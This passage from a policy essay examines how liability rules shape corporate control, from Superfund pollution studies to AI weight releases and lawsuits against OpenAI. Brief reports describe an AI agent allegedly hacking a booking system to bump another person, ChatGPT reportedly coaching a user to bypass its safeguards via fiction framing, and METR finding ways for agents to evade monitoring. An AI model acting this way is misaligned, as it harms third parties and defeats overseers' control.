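Pollution also changes with the economy, technology and other laws, so comparing its levels before and after 1998 wouldn't isolate the decision's effect. Akey and Appel instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in regions where the law changed with the change elsewhere. Suppose that plants in the affected regions went from 100 tons of pollution to 112, while plants elsewhere went from 100 to 105. The method assumes that the 5-ton increase would have happened everywhere without the decision, and attributes only the other 7 tons to it.

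This comparison works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the decision. Nobody can verify that, but the groups had similar trends before the decision, which makes it more plausible. The study also compared plants with the same parent company, and plants that used the same chemicals. The data came from yearly reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1994 and 2003 and covered the plants of 6,953 parent companies. About half the plants were in regions that had used a control test.

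In the five years after the decision, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Those plants also cut production-related abatement, such as modifying equipment or piping to create less waste, by 15–17%. Akey and Appel detected no change in how much the plants produced, so the extra pollution seems to have come from weaker precautions rather than increased production.

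Several checks support this explanation. In the same regions, plants with no parent company showed no increase. Air and water pollution, which Superfund cleanups mostly don't target, didn't detectably change either. Investors also seem to have expected the decision to help parent companies. Around the Supreme Court hearing, shares in parents with many affected plants rose by roughly 1% relative to other parents' shares, but they didn't rise similarly when the Court announced its decision.

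The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. About 85% of the reports listed no ground pollution, so Akey and Appel used a logarithmic measure. The 5–9% is a share of that measure's average, not of the pounds of pollution. Their detailed results for abatement range from 16% to 35%, depending on the sample and the controls.

Scholars also disagree about which courts had used a broad test. Hopkins counts the Seventh Circuit among them, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but Akey and Appel put its plants in the comparison group. If Hopkins is right, the decision also relaxed the law for some comparison plants, so the true effect is probably larger than the study found. Leaving out any one circuit didn't change the overall result.

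### Less liability or less oversight

*Bestfoods* reduced parent companies' liability in general, which gave them less reason to pay for precautions. It also changed which kinds of supervision were legally risky. Because both changes happened at once, the study does not prove that control tests make companies neglect safety.

In regions with an ability-to-control test, parent companies had gained little by staying out of a subsidiary's business, because owning it already gave them the ability to control it. The decision removed a liability they could hardly avoid, so one would expect more pollution.

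Even before *Bestfoods*, a parent company in regions with an actual-control test could avoid liability by not supervising its subsidiary closely. Arlen and MacLeod's theory implies that some parents therefore supervised too little. *Bestfoods* let parents do most kinds of supervision without becoming liable, so those parents could have started supervising more closely, and pollution might have fallen.

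Pollution rose by similar amounts in both kinds of region. Either few parent companies had been holding back on supervision, or the benefit of their extra attention was smaller than the harm from reduced liability. The study has no data on how closely parent companies supervised their subsidiaries, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

The new rule also penalizes one kind of oversight, because a parent that sends its own staff to take charge of a subsidiary's waste could become liable as an operator and can avoid that risk by leaving the waste to the subsidiary. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court sent the case back partly because the parent's own environmental affairs director had played a conspicuous part in handling the plant's toxic risks. Some of the increase in pollution may therefore have come from parents that stopped helping. But parents still approved their subsidiaries' major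 investments, so they could also have stayed closely involved and used their influence to cut spending on abatement.

The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries with poor credit and parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. That fits the judgment-proof problem, since a parent's liability matters most when the subsidiary can't pay. It also suggests that an AI developer short of money would respond more strongly to a change in liability than a rich one, though both might respond. Plants with publicly traded parents reacted about three times as strongly as the whole sample.

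The most useful result for the AI debate is that a broad control test protected the public better than the narrow rule that replaced it. Under the narrow rule, set by *Bestfoods*, many parent companies were no longer liable unless they ran the plant themselves. Replacing a control test helps only if the new rule keeps the company liable.

Companies also seem to arrange their structure with liability in mind. Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal examined 7,400 businesses belonging to the 67 largest chemical groups with American headquarters, according to a 2024 summary by the Strategic Management Society. Only 6% of the sites did heavily polluting work, and most of those belonged to subsidiaries several layers below the parent. They were further from the parent when its home state had strict environmental standards. Bansal said that more layers make it harder to prove that the parent took part and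 "easier to justify its ignorance". The study shows a correlation, and groups may have other reasons for this structure, such as having bought the polluting companies with their existing owners in place.

### Banks that could influence a borrower

A bank that lends to a factory usually has less power over it than a parent company has over its subsidiary. The bank may take the factory's land or machinery as security, which it can seize if the borrower doesn't repay. The original Superfund law exempted lenders holding such security as long as they didn't participate in managing the site, but it didn't define participation.

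In 1990 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, interpreted the exemption narrowly in *United States v. Fleet Factors*. A lender could lose its protection if its role in the borrower's finances indicated "a capacity to influence the corporation's treatment of hazardous wastes", even if it had never used that capacity. A Pennsylvania trial court had earlier held that a lender was safe if it stayed out of the borrower's day-to-day production. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, points out that lenders normally attach conditions to loans and inspect sites to protect their collateral, and that doing so could now expose them to cleanup costs.

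A brief asking the Supreme Court to review *Fleet Factors* warned that old industrial sites would stand empty and more borrowers would go bankrupt, because lenders would rarely find it worth the risk to help them through financial trouble. Mondaq's *Managing Lender Liability* quotes the brief and says it accurately predicted the shock that followed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In a survey of 30 leading commercial mortgage banking firms by Environmental Warranty, an environmental insurer, 87% said that fear of environmental risks had delayed transactions, and 40% had backed out of deals at the last moment because they feared liability for cleanup costs (American Banker, *Environmental Risk Real to Mortgage Banks*). The sample was small, and an environmental insurer has an interest in publicizing lenders' fears. The results also don't separate the effect of *Fleet Factors*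 from other reasons to avoid contaminated land, such as its lower value. Some of the firms' caution was probably sensible, since 70% had found unexpected environmental problems on properties for which they had arranged loans.

The EPA tried to reassure lenders with a rule in 1992, but a court struck it down because the agency had no authority to decide who was liable. Congress then changed the statute in September 1996, using a provision deep inside a spending law several thousand pages long (Buzbee 1996). The provision adopted part of the failed EPA rule, according to WilmerHale's *Limits on Lender and Fiduciary Liability*.

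Under the 1996 law, a lender doesn't participate in management by "merely having the capacity to influence, or the unexercised right to control" a site. According to Bellon, a lender can safely write environmental conditions into a loan, inspect the site, enforce the loan's terms and require the borrower to deal with a leak. It becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or acts like the site's manager.

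Pollution went up after the change, even though letting lenders monitor their borrowers without risking liability seems like a good way to protect oversight. Using a sample of about 3,400 plants between 1992 and 1999, Bellon compared the 250 in the Eleventh Circuit, where the law made the most difference, with those in the rest of the country. After the change, on-site pollution of the kind Superfund covers rose by about 13% at the Eleventh Circuit plants relative to the others. The share of plants that violated hazardous waste rules in a given year rose by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with a sample average of roughly 12%.

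Production didn't detectably change, and employment rose by about 2%. Investment in cleaner processes fell, but the estimate has changed a lot between versions of the paper. The 2021 draft reported a 37% drop in process-related abatement, while the latest version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), reports a 14.7% drop in investment in abatement technologies.

The likely explanation is that the 1996 law allowed lenders to monitor borrowers but gave them no reason to do it. A bank was protected whether it inspected a factory every month or never visited. Section 230's first protection has the same weakness, since it covers websites whether or not they moderate. Before 1996, a lender in the Eleventh Circuit could lose a lot of money if its borrower contaminated the land, so it had a reason to care about the borrower's waste, even though monitoring closely carried some legal risk.

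Some economists had predicted that freeing lenders from liability would instead reduce pollution, because liable lenders charge more for loans and a borrower with less money may cut its spending on safety. Bellon's results suggest that any such effect was smaller than the effect of lenders caring less about their borrowers' waste. The 2026 version of the paper also finds that lenders with more liability risk charged more for loans, which gave borrowers a financial reason to pollute less, and may have used shorter loans to monitor them. A lender can therefore influence a borrower's safety without directing any of its work.

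This evidence is weaker than Akey and Appel's, because only one region had the broad rule. Anything else that happened to factories in Alabama, Florida and Georgia after 1996 could distort the result. Bellon found no unusual changes in 12 measures of those states' taxes, economies and public finances, and no effect on air pollution. In 1998, the *Bestfoods* decision also changed the law for parent companies in the same three states. But most of the increase in pollution had appeared by 1997, so *Bestfoods* can't explain all of it.

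### Hazardous work and small firms

Parent companies and lenders usually stayed connected to the plants in these studies. A company can also stop doing dangerous work itself and buy the result from a smaller firm. Outsourcing is closer to publishing model weights, because the company gives up the ability to direct the work.

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied sold the company the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes Kepone dust all over the plant's floor and fumes that sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32. Allied was also illegally dumping Kepone into the James River, so contracting out the work wasn't the only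 cause of the danger.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern across the American economy, focusing on hazards that injure people long after exposure, such as chemicals that give workers cancer. When the workers fall ill, a large company will probably still exist and have money to pay them, while a small contractor may have closed years earlier. Large companies therefore had a reason to move the dangerous work elsewhere when liability for such diseases grew in the early 1970s.

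If companies were moving risky work into small firms to avoid liability, more small firms should have appeared in risky industries. Ringleb and Wiggins tested this with data on new small firms from 1967 to 1980, and concluded that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%.

That is a remarkably large effect, but the evidence is indirect. Counting new companies doesn't show whether they took over work from larger ones, and many other things changed during the 1970s, including energy prices, safety regulation and foreign competition. A study that followed individual contracts would be more convincing.

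Later research partly supports this account. Alberini and Austin studied chemical spills from 1987 to 1995, as more American states made polluters strictly liable for cleanups. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which at first made it seem ineffective. After adjusting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe. They also found signs that riskier work had moved to small firms, which had less to lose. But a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* reports that the number of small firms hadn't necessarily grown. Existing small firms may have specialized in dangerous work instead, which is hard to reconcile with a 20% increase in their number.

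The most direct evidence about oversight comes from the petrochemical industry. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, summarizes research by James Rebitzer, who found that liability rules for employers had encouraged large companies to hire outsiders to train and supervise some of the workers at their plants, even though the companies were often better at safety training. The law discouraged supervision by the party most able to provide it, as critics of control tests would predict. A company could still choose its contractors carefully, but their workers got less of its expertise.

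### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress then greatly increased liability for oil spills, and many states allowed unlimited claims. Shipping experts expected the large oil companies to stop carrying their own oil and leave the job to small operators with old ships and little money. President Bush raised the same concern when he signed the new federal law.

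Brooks found instead that the major oil companies were carrying more crude oil in American waters than before the accident, both in total and as a share of all shipments. He explains this with a model in which an oil company that hires a small carrier may still have to pay for part of a spill.

In one example, an oil company hires a small carrier for a shipment that is worth 100 if it arrives safely and nothing if there is an accident. Careful shipping costs 10 and has a 1% chance of an accident, while careless shipping costs 2 and has a 2% chance. An accident does 1,000 of damage, but the carrier has only 500 to pay for it. The oil company can't see how careful the carrier is, and a bonus large enough to make it careful would cost too much.

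If the oil company ships the oil itself, it is careful and earns 79 on average. If it hires the carrier, the carrier is careless, and the two companies together earn 86 minus what the oil company expects to pay for damage the carrier can't cover. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a court makes the oil company pay for that damage.

| Damage from an accident | Joint profit if the oil company ships the oil | Joint profit if it hires the carrier | Choice |
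|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 80 | Hire the carrier |
| 2,000 | 69 | 68 | Ship the oil itself |

Raising the damages makes the oil company keep the work in-house, because hiring the careless carrier becomes too expensive. If courts never made the oil company pay for the carrier's accidents, joint profit from hiring the carrier would stay at 86, and higher damages would only make contracting out more attractive. The key factor is the chance of remaining liable after giving up control, which is close to q in the earlier worked example.

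The model fits what happened, but that doesn't prove its explanation is right. After so much publicity, an oil company might have kept its shipping in-house to protect its reputation. Brooks also found no evidence that oil companies monitor their own ships better than they monitor independent carriers, so it is unclear whether the change made shipping safer.

Oil and industrial disease may differ because a spill is easy to trace. The oil is visible, and investigators soon know which ship it came from and whose cargo it was. A worker who develops cancer 20 years after handling a chemical may struggle to prove who was responsible, and his employer may no longer exist. Companies have more reason to contract out work when any harm is unlikely to be traced back to them. Attacks that use downloaded models are closer to industrial disease in this respect.

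### Uber's drivers

Uber gave up control and took it back within about 18 months, a reversal that none of these studies covered. A California law that took effect in January 2020 presumed that workers were employees unless the company could show, among other things, that they were free from its control. Employees would have cost Uber far more than contractors.

Uber responded by changing its app for California drivers. It showed them where a trip was going and roughly what it would pay before they accepted it, made it easier to turn trips down, and later let them set their own prices as a multiple of the usual fare. In November 2020, voters approved Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let Uber and similar companies treat drivers as contractors. In the spring of 2021, Uber stopped letting drivers set prices and showed trip details in advance only to drivers who accepted enough requests.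 The company said drivers had been rejecting so many requests that the service had become unreliable.

The timing is hard to explain without the law. Uber gave up control it valued when that control was legally risky, and took much of it back once the risk had passed. Both changes were quick because they only required new software. But Uber was also fighting a lawsuit by the state and campaigning for the ballot measure, so it had an unusually strong reason to show the public that its drivers were independent. Uber gave up control over prices and trips, not over safety, and many drivers liked having more choice. The episode shows that a company will give up or take back control for legal reasons, but it does not show that anybody was hurt as a result.

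### Franchisors that help less

Safety was more central to a dispute about franchises. In a franchise, a local owner (the franchisee) runs a business such as a restaurant or hotel under a national brand. The brand's owner (the franchisor) controls the menu and logo but usually leaves hiring and pay to the franchisee. In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union rights, broadened its test for when two companies jointly employ the same workers. The board could now count indirect control over workers, as well as a right to control them that a company had never used.

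Franchisors said they responded to the broad joint-employer test by giving franchisees less help with things such as recruiting, training and employee handbooks, in case that help made them joint employers. If they did, they withdrew the kind of support that might have prevented harassment or accidents. These reports come from surveys sponsored by the US Chamber of Commerce and the franchise industry's trade group, the International Franchise Association, which were both campaigning against the test.

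People who answer a survey from their own trade group know which answers will help it. The surveys also had no comparison group, so they can't show what franchisors would have done under the old test. They do cover the relevant behavior, though, which the pollution studies don't. The Board returned to a narrower test in 2020. It adopted another broad one in 2023, but a federal judge in Texas struck that down before it took effect. A researcher could compare franchisors' training records across these changes, which would be better evidence than the surveys.

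### What each rule discourages

Rules based on capacity and rules based on exercised control both give companies something to avoid, but not the same thing.

| Rule | Safest response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to control | End the relationship or give up the power | Mortgage bankers backed out of deals, but pollution was lower than after Congress protected lenders |
| Actual control | Keep the power and use it as little as possible | Pollution was lower than after *Bestfoods*, though some parents may have supervised less than they should |
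| Running the plant | Supervise the money and leave the waste to others | Pollution rose and abatement fell |

Under a capacity rule, a bank gains little by neglecting an existing borrower, because it may be liable either way. It is more likely to avoid liability by not lending. Under a rule based on exercised control, the bank can lend freely but has a reason not to ask what the borrower does with its waste.

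An AI agent's developer is like a bank that has already made a loan. The pollution studies therefore support capacity rules for hosted models, as long as the developer keeps hosting them.

The studies are much less reassuring about released weights, because the companies in them couldn't easily give up their capacity while leaving the danger in place. A parent company had to find a buyer for its subsidiary and lose the profits. If a bank refused a loan, the factory might never have opened. A published model, by contrast, keeps working without its developer, and the studies don't show how many developers would publish to escape a capacity rule.

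## What AI developers have done and said

An AI developer can escape a capacity rule just by publishing its model's weights, whereas a polluting company in the Superfund studies could rarely escape one without selling its plant. Several large developers have published weights, and the reasons they give are mostly commercial, though they have had good cause not to mention legal ones.

### Who publishes weights

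For years, Meta was the best-known American company that published its models. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, as its phone apps had depended on Apple's rules. He also hoped Llama models would become an industry standard. He added that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. In the worked example's terms, v, the commercial value of control, was close to zero or negative for Meta.

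A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because more capable systems raised new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta launched a model called Muse Spark without publishing its weights, though it said it hoped to publish later versions. No change in liability law explains the move, but Meta had spent heavily on the new models by then, so it probably had more to gain from keeping them to itself.

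OpenAI sells access to its models, but in August 2025 it also released the weights of two, called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. It did not release the weights of its strongest models. OpenAI said the gpt-oss models would help organizations that couldn't afford hosted models or wanted to run a model on their own computers, and would spread AI built on democratic values. Because it couldn't recall the weights once they were public, OpenAI first trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

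Amazon has a different business because it rents out computers, so it can earn money when other companies run a free model on them. In a December 2026 comparison, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo as the best American model with downloadable weights.

China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best such model from any country in Raschka's comparison. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that publishing was more a matter of culture than business and helped attract talented people. Publishing also lets foreign companies use a Chinese model without sending their data to China. Avoiding American lawsuits is a less likely motive, because a victim would struggle to collect damages from a company with few assets in the United States, regardless of how it released its model.

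### Liability in licenses and company filings

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache license, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license. Both licenses disclaim liability for damage. Meta's Llama license also requires users to cover Meta's losses if someone sues Meta over their use of the model.

These clauses are weak evidence that liability drives releases, because companies that host models put similar terms in their contracts. They also don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as a patient's family if an attacker used Llama to shut down a hospital.

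Securities filings also give little evidence of whether developers publish weights to avoid lawsuits. In its annual reports, Meta warns investors about harmful content, defamation and other AI risks, and says it is uncertain how laws on online services apply to AI output. These warnings cover both the AI that Meta runs and the AI it gives away. A company that published weights to avoid lawsuits would be unlikely to say so in a public filing, particularly after record companies used Sean Parker's memo about staying ignorant against Napster.

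Meta has, however, restricted a release because of legal risk. Its licenses for some Llama models that handle images withhold permission from people and companies based in the European Union. Meta had said that European regulation was too unpredictable. The main dispute was over privacy and training data, not accidents.

### What developers said about SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, would have left developers with some responsibility for altered copies of those models. Developers therefore had to say publicly how they thought liability would affect open release.

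Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing models by making them liable for what other people did with those models. OpenAI also opposed it, saying the rules should be federal and the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic, which hosts its models, asked for less enforcement before any harm occurred and more reliance on liability afterwards. It later wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

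Meta's position comes closest to a public statement that liability affects release decisions. It implies that q, the share of harm a developer expects to pay for after giving up control, was low enough for Meta to publish its model, and that the bill would have raised q. But Meta was lobbying, like the franchisors who answered their trade group's surveys, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Its argument also shows only that new liability for strangers' misuse might stop a release, not that Meta published its model to escape liability for its own service.

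### Flagged messages in the Raine case

Lawsuits against OpenAI give better evidence on a related question, which is whether watching users makes a developer easier to sue.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

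Much of the case rests on OpenAI's own records. According to Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems also classified 377 messages as self-harm content. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the plaintiffs allege that the company monitored the chats in real time, with confidence above 90% for some messages, and could have intervened. They also allege that OpenAI could have ended dangerous conversations and sent users to safety resources (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

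If OpenAI had lacked such a system, the parents would not have had the figure of 377. They could still have sued over what the chatbot wrote and argued that the lack of a warning system was careless. The flags made their case more vivid because they suggest that OpenAI had the means to notice and did nothing useful with it.

OpenAI also used the records when it answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and hadn't caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said Raine had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts years before he used it.

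No court has settled how much the flags matter. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families in a San Francisco court case do not yet know whether the law can hold a developer responsible. By December 2026, San Francisco Superior Court had 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

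### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The Raine case involves automatic flags. The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also involve a decision that OpenAI's staff made after reviewing the conversations.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar for "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided the case didn't meet its "higher threshold" for doing so, MobileSyrup reports. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother, her half-brother and six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. She had opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't discover until after the attack.

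The parents of a badly wounded girl sued in March, according to The Associated Press (2026). Seven families sued in California in April, and people who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints in September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued later that month.

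Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Canadian police, but were overruled by the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologized for not alerting the police.

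OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that the shooting involved Canadian policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools.

In a later motion, which became public on December 7, OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has ever applied this duty to an AI company. A therapist has a professional relationship with each patient and usually knows who is under threat. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, but in this case its staff had singled out one of them.

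In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is easier to make when nobody at the company has looked at an account than when the company has closed it for gun violence.

OpenAI's records also help its defense. The company says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. However, the magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

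Developers that keep conversations also risk having them made public. OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs sealed, but on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley let it redact only narrow portions, such as advice on making weapons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no specific, compelling reason for more secrecy. She hadn't ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning, and the request to move the cases was still pending.

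### If the model had been on her own computer

If Van Rootselaar had downloaded gpt-oss and run it at home, OpenAI would have had no account to close, no messages to flag and nothing to tell the police, even though it trained that model too. The table groups the allegations in the two cases by what they depend on.

| Allegation | What it depends on | Against a developer of released weights |
|---|---|---|
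| Staff saw a threat and didn't call the police | Flags and human review | Not available, because the developer never sees the conversation |
| The company aided and abetted the attacker | Knowledge of what the user was planning | Very weak, for the same reason |
| The company could have ended the conversation | Power to step in | Not available for a copy at home, but possible against a company that hosts the copy |
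| The model encouraged violence or self-harm | How the developer trained and tested it | Available as negligence, and perhaps as product liability |
| The company didn't warn users of the danger | What the developer knew at release | Available |

The Raines could therefore bring much of their case against a developer of released weights, but the Tumbler Ridge families would lose their main claim, because a duty to warn means little if the developer never learns of the threat. A developer that thinks only about failure-to-warn claims has a legal reason to publish its weights.

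A developer has much less reason to keep hosting its model but stop monitoring its use. The Raine complaint relies on what OpenAI could have done as well as on what it saw, and a developer that ignored its logs would still be able to act. It would have fewer damaging documents, but plaintiffs could argue that it had deliberately avoided learning about the harm.

The most dangerous position seems to be the one von Lohmann warned file-sharing companies about, in which a company monitors its users but only partly acts on what it finds. OpenAI found and closed the account, but did not call the police or notice the replacement account. It has since strengthened its safeguards, and it says it notifies the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others. These changes increase its control, and the motive could be worry about lawsuits, shame over what happened, or fear of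 new laws.

Closer oversight can also drive users away. OpenAI says that after a run of safer answers in the fall of 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the new model and said she would switch to another AI tool. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If she did switch, the stricter safeguards moved some of her conversations to a tool OpenAI couldn't monitor. OpenAI gave this account in its own defense, and it doesn't establish what she used instead.

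### More monitoring during more lawsuits

If monitoring mainly helped plaintiffs, developers should have cut back on it in 2026, when their legal exposure was growing quickly. Bond counted more than 30 earlier suits over physical or mental harm to chatbot users or others, most of them about ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14, eight more states announced suits, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares to the states' earlier claims against Meta. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its model's break-in at Hugging Face.

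OpenAI and Anthropic have let outsiders examine them more closely. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

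Some of what these outsiders wrote could help a plaintiff suing a developer. In an October review, METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that the report couldn't exclude the possibility that the models had harmful aims. METR also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. It found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring some of its training runs at all. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

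Arlen and Kraakman's perverse effect can't be overwhelming if companies invite this monitoring, but it may still influence what they do at the margin. Most of the new monitoring covers the companies' own agents, not customers' conversations, and the companies can redact some of what a court might later read. Nobody knows how much more they would investigate or disclose if plaintiffs couldn't use the results.

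Negligence law could even be one reason for the expansion. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and a company with a good monitoring record would be harder to beat in court. The companies were also under pressure from governments after their models broke into other organizations' systems, which could also explain the expansion.

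OpenAI and Anthropic have a simpler, financial reason to keep hosting their models. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter. Giving up hosting would risk a lot of revenue in exchange for lower liability. But this better explains why the companies keep the power to supervise than why they use it. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, complained to Bond that only people who profit from these safety systems check them.

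### Other reasons for letting go

Publishing a model's weights can win users from a company that charges for access and lead outside programmers to build their tools around the model. Those motives fit both Meta's early releases and its later caution, once it hoped to compete with the best hosted models.

Governments have encouraged publication too. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended supporting open models, partly so that American ones could become the world standard. China's government has also backed open-source AI. Many researchers think scientists should share their work, and a laboratory that agrees may find it easier to hire them. A developer can have any of these motives without thinking about lawsuits, though a legal advantage could strengthen them.

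Customer demand is the obvious explanation for why developers build autonomous agents. OpenAI began rolling out a system of agents called Dots on October 1, 2026, while the Tumbler Ridge suits were in court. People buy such agents to avoid doing the work themselves, and having to approve every step would defeat the purpose. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Nothing suggests that he or the developer let the agent act on its own to gain a legal defense.

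In the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI has reportedly based its defense on the user's history, the user's actions and the limits of its own duties, not on a claim that the system acted on its own. A developer selling autonomy to escape liability would probably make that claim. However, both cases involve a chatbot rather than an agent working alone, so they are a limited test.

### Evidence that could settle it

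Comparing release decisions before and after a change in liability law would be much more informative than letters and press releases. The new European product liability rules offer one chance to do this, because they apply to products launched after December 8, 2026, and slightly favor developers that actually lose control.

A researcher could compare developers with a large European business to those with almost none. Suppose the first group published weights for 40% of its new models in the year before the change and 50% in the year after, while the second group went from 40% to 42%. Using the difference-in-differences method from the pollution studies, the researcher would attribute 8 points of the first group's 10-point increase to the new rules. These numbers are invented, and a real study would be much less precise because only a few dozen developers matter and their models change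 every few months. The researcher would also have to compare models of similar ability, because developers may keep a more dangerous model private for safety reasons.

Each rival explanation implies a different pattern of publishing. If market share is the main motive, a developer should publish when it is behind its competitors and stop when it catches up, regardless of the law. If national policy matters most, developers in one country should change course together after their government does. Liability should matter more to companies rich enough to be worth suing, especially those that earn little from hosting. Within one company, it should affect the models whose harm would be hardest to trace.

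For hosted models, the useful data are about staffing and record-keeping, not releases. If Corley rules that closing an account for violence creates a duty to warn, researchers could check whether developers then call the police more often, store conversations for less time or assign fewer people to read them. Developers rarely publish these figures, but plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal emails. An email in which an executive weighed the risk of a lawsuit against having a monitoring system would be more convincing than any of the companies' public statements.

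## Rules that would remove the advantage of letting go

If developers can reduce their liability by giving up control, lawmakers can change the rules for those that do. California has made a small change of this kind, and scholars and members of Congress have proposed stronger rules.

The worked example offers a way to compare the rules. The chatbot developer spends $0.5 million a year on monitoring and leaves $0.5 million of expected harm. The agent developer could monitor but doesn't, and the weights developer can't, so each spends nothing and leaves $2 million of expected harm. A rule removes the advantage of letting go if the agent and weights developers both expect to pay more under it than the chatbot developer does.

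### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, which the bill added, these defendants can't use the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A company in California therefore can't argue, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

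California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. In its 2025 analysis of the bill, the state's Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defense. The law's main benefit is that victims won't have to spend years in court defeating it.

AB 316 still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault. Suppose victims sue the agent developer for negligence, and courts regard its lack of monitoring as careless. With no defense, the developer would pay $2 million a year. If it expected the autonomy defense to succeed four times in five, it would expect to pay only $0.4 million, less than the $0.5 million that monitoring costs. AB 316 bars that defense, which brings the expected cost back to $2 million, so the developer starts monitoring. But if it can win just as often by arguing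 that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, the expected cost falls to $0.4 million again. An agent that chooses its own steps is hard to predict, so a developer can present much of the barred argument as one about foreseeability.

AB 316 changes even less for the developer that released its model's weights. That developer can't blame the model, but it can still blame the stranger who removed the safeguards. It can also argue that it had no way to stop him, because the law bars the argument that the AI acted independently but not the argument that the developer lacked control. The chatbot developer's position stays the same.

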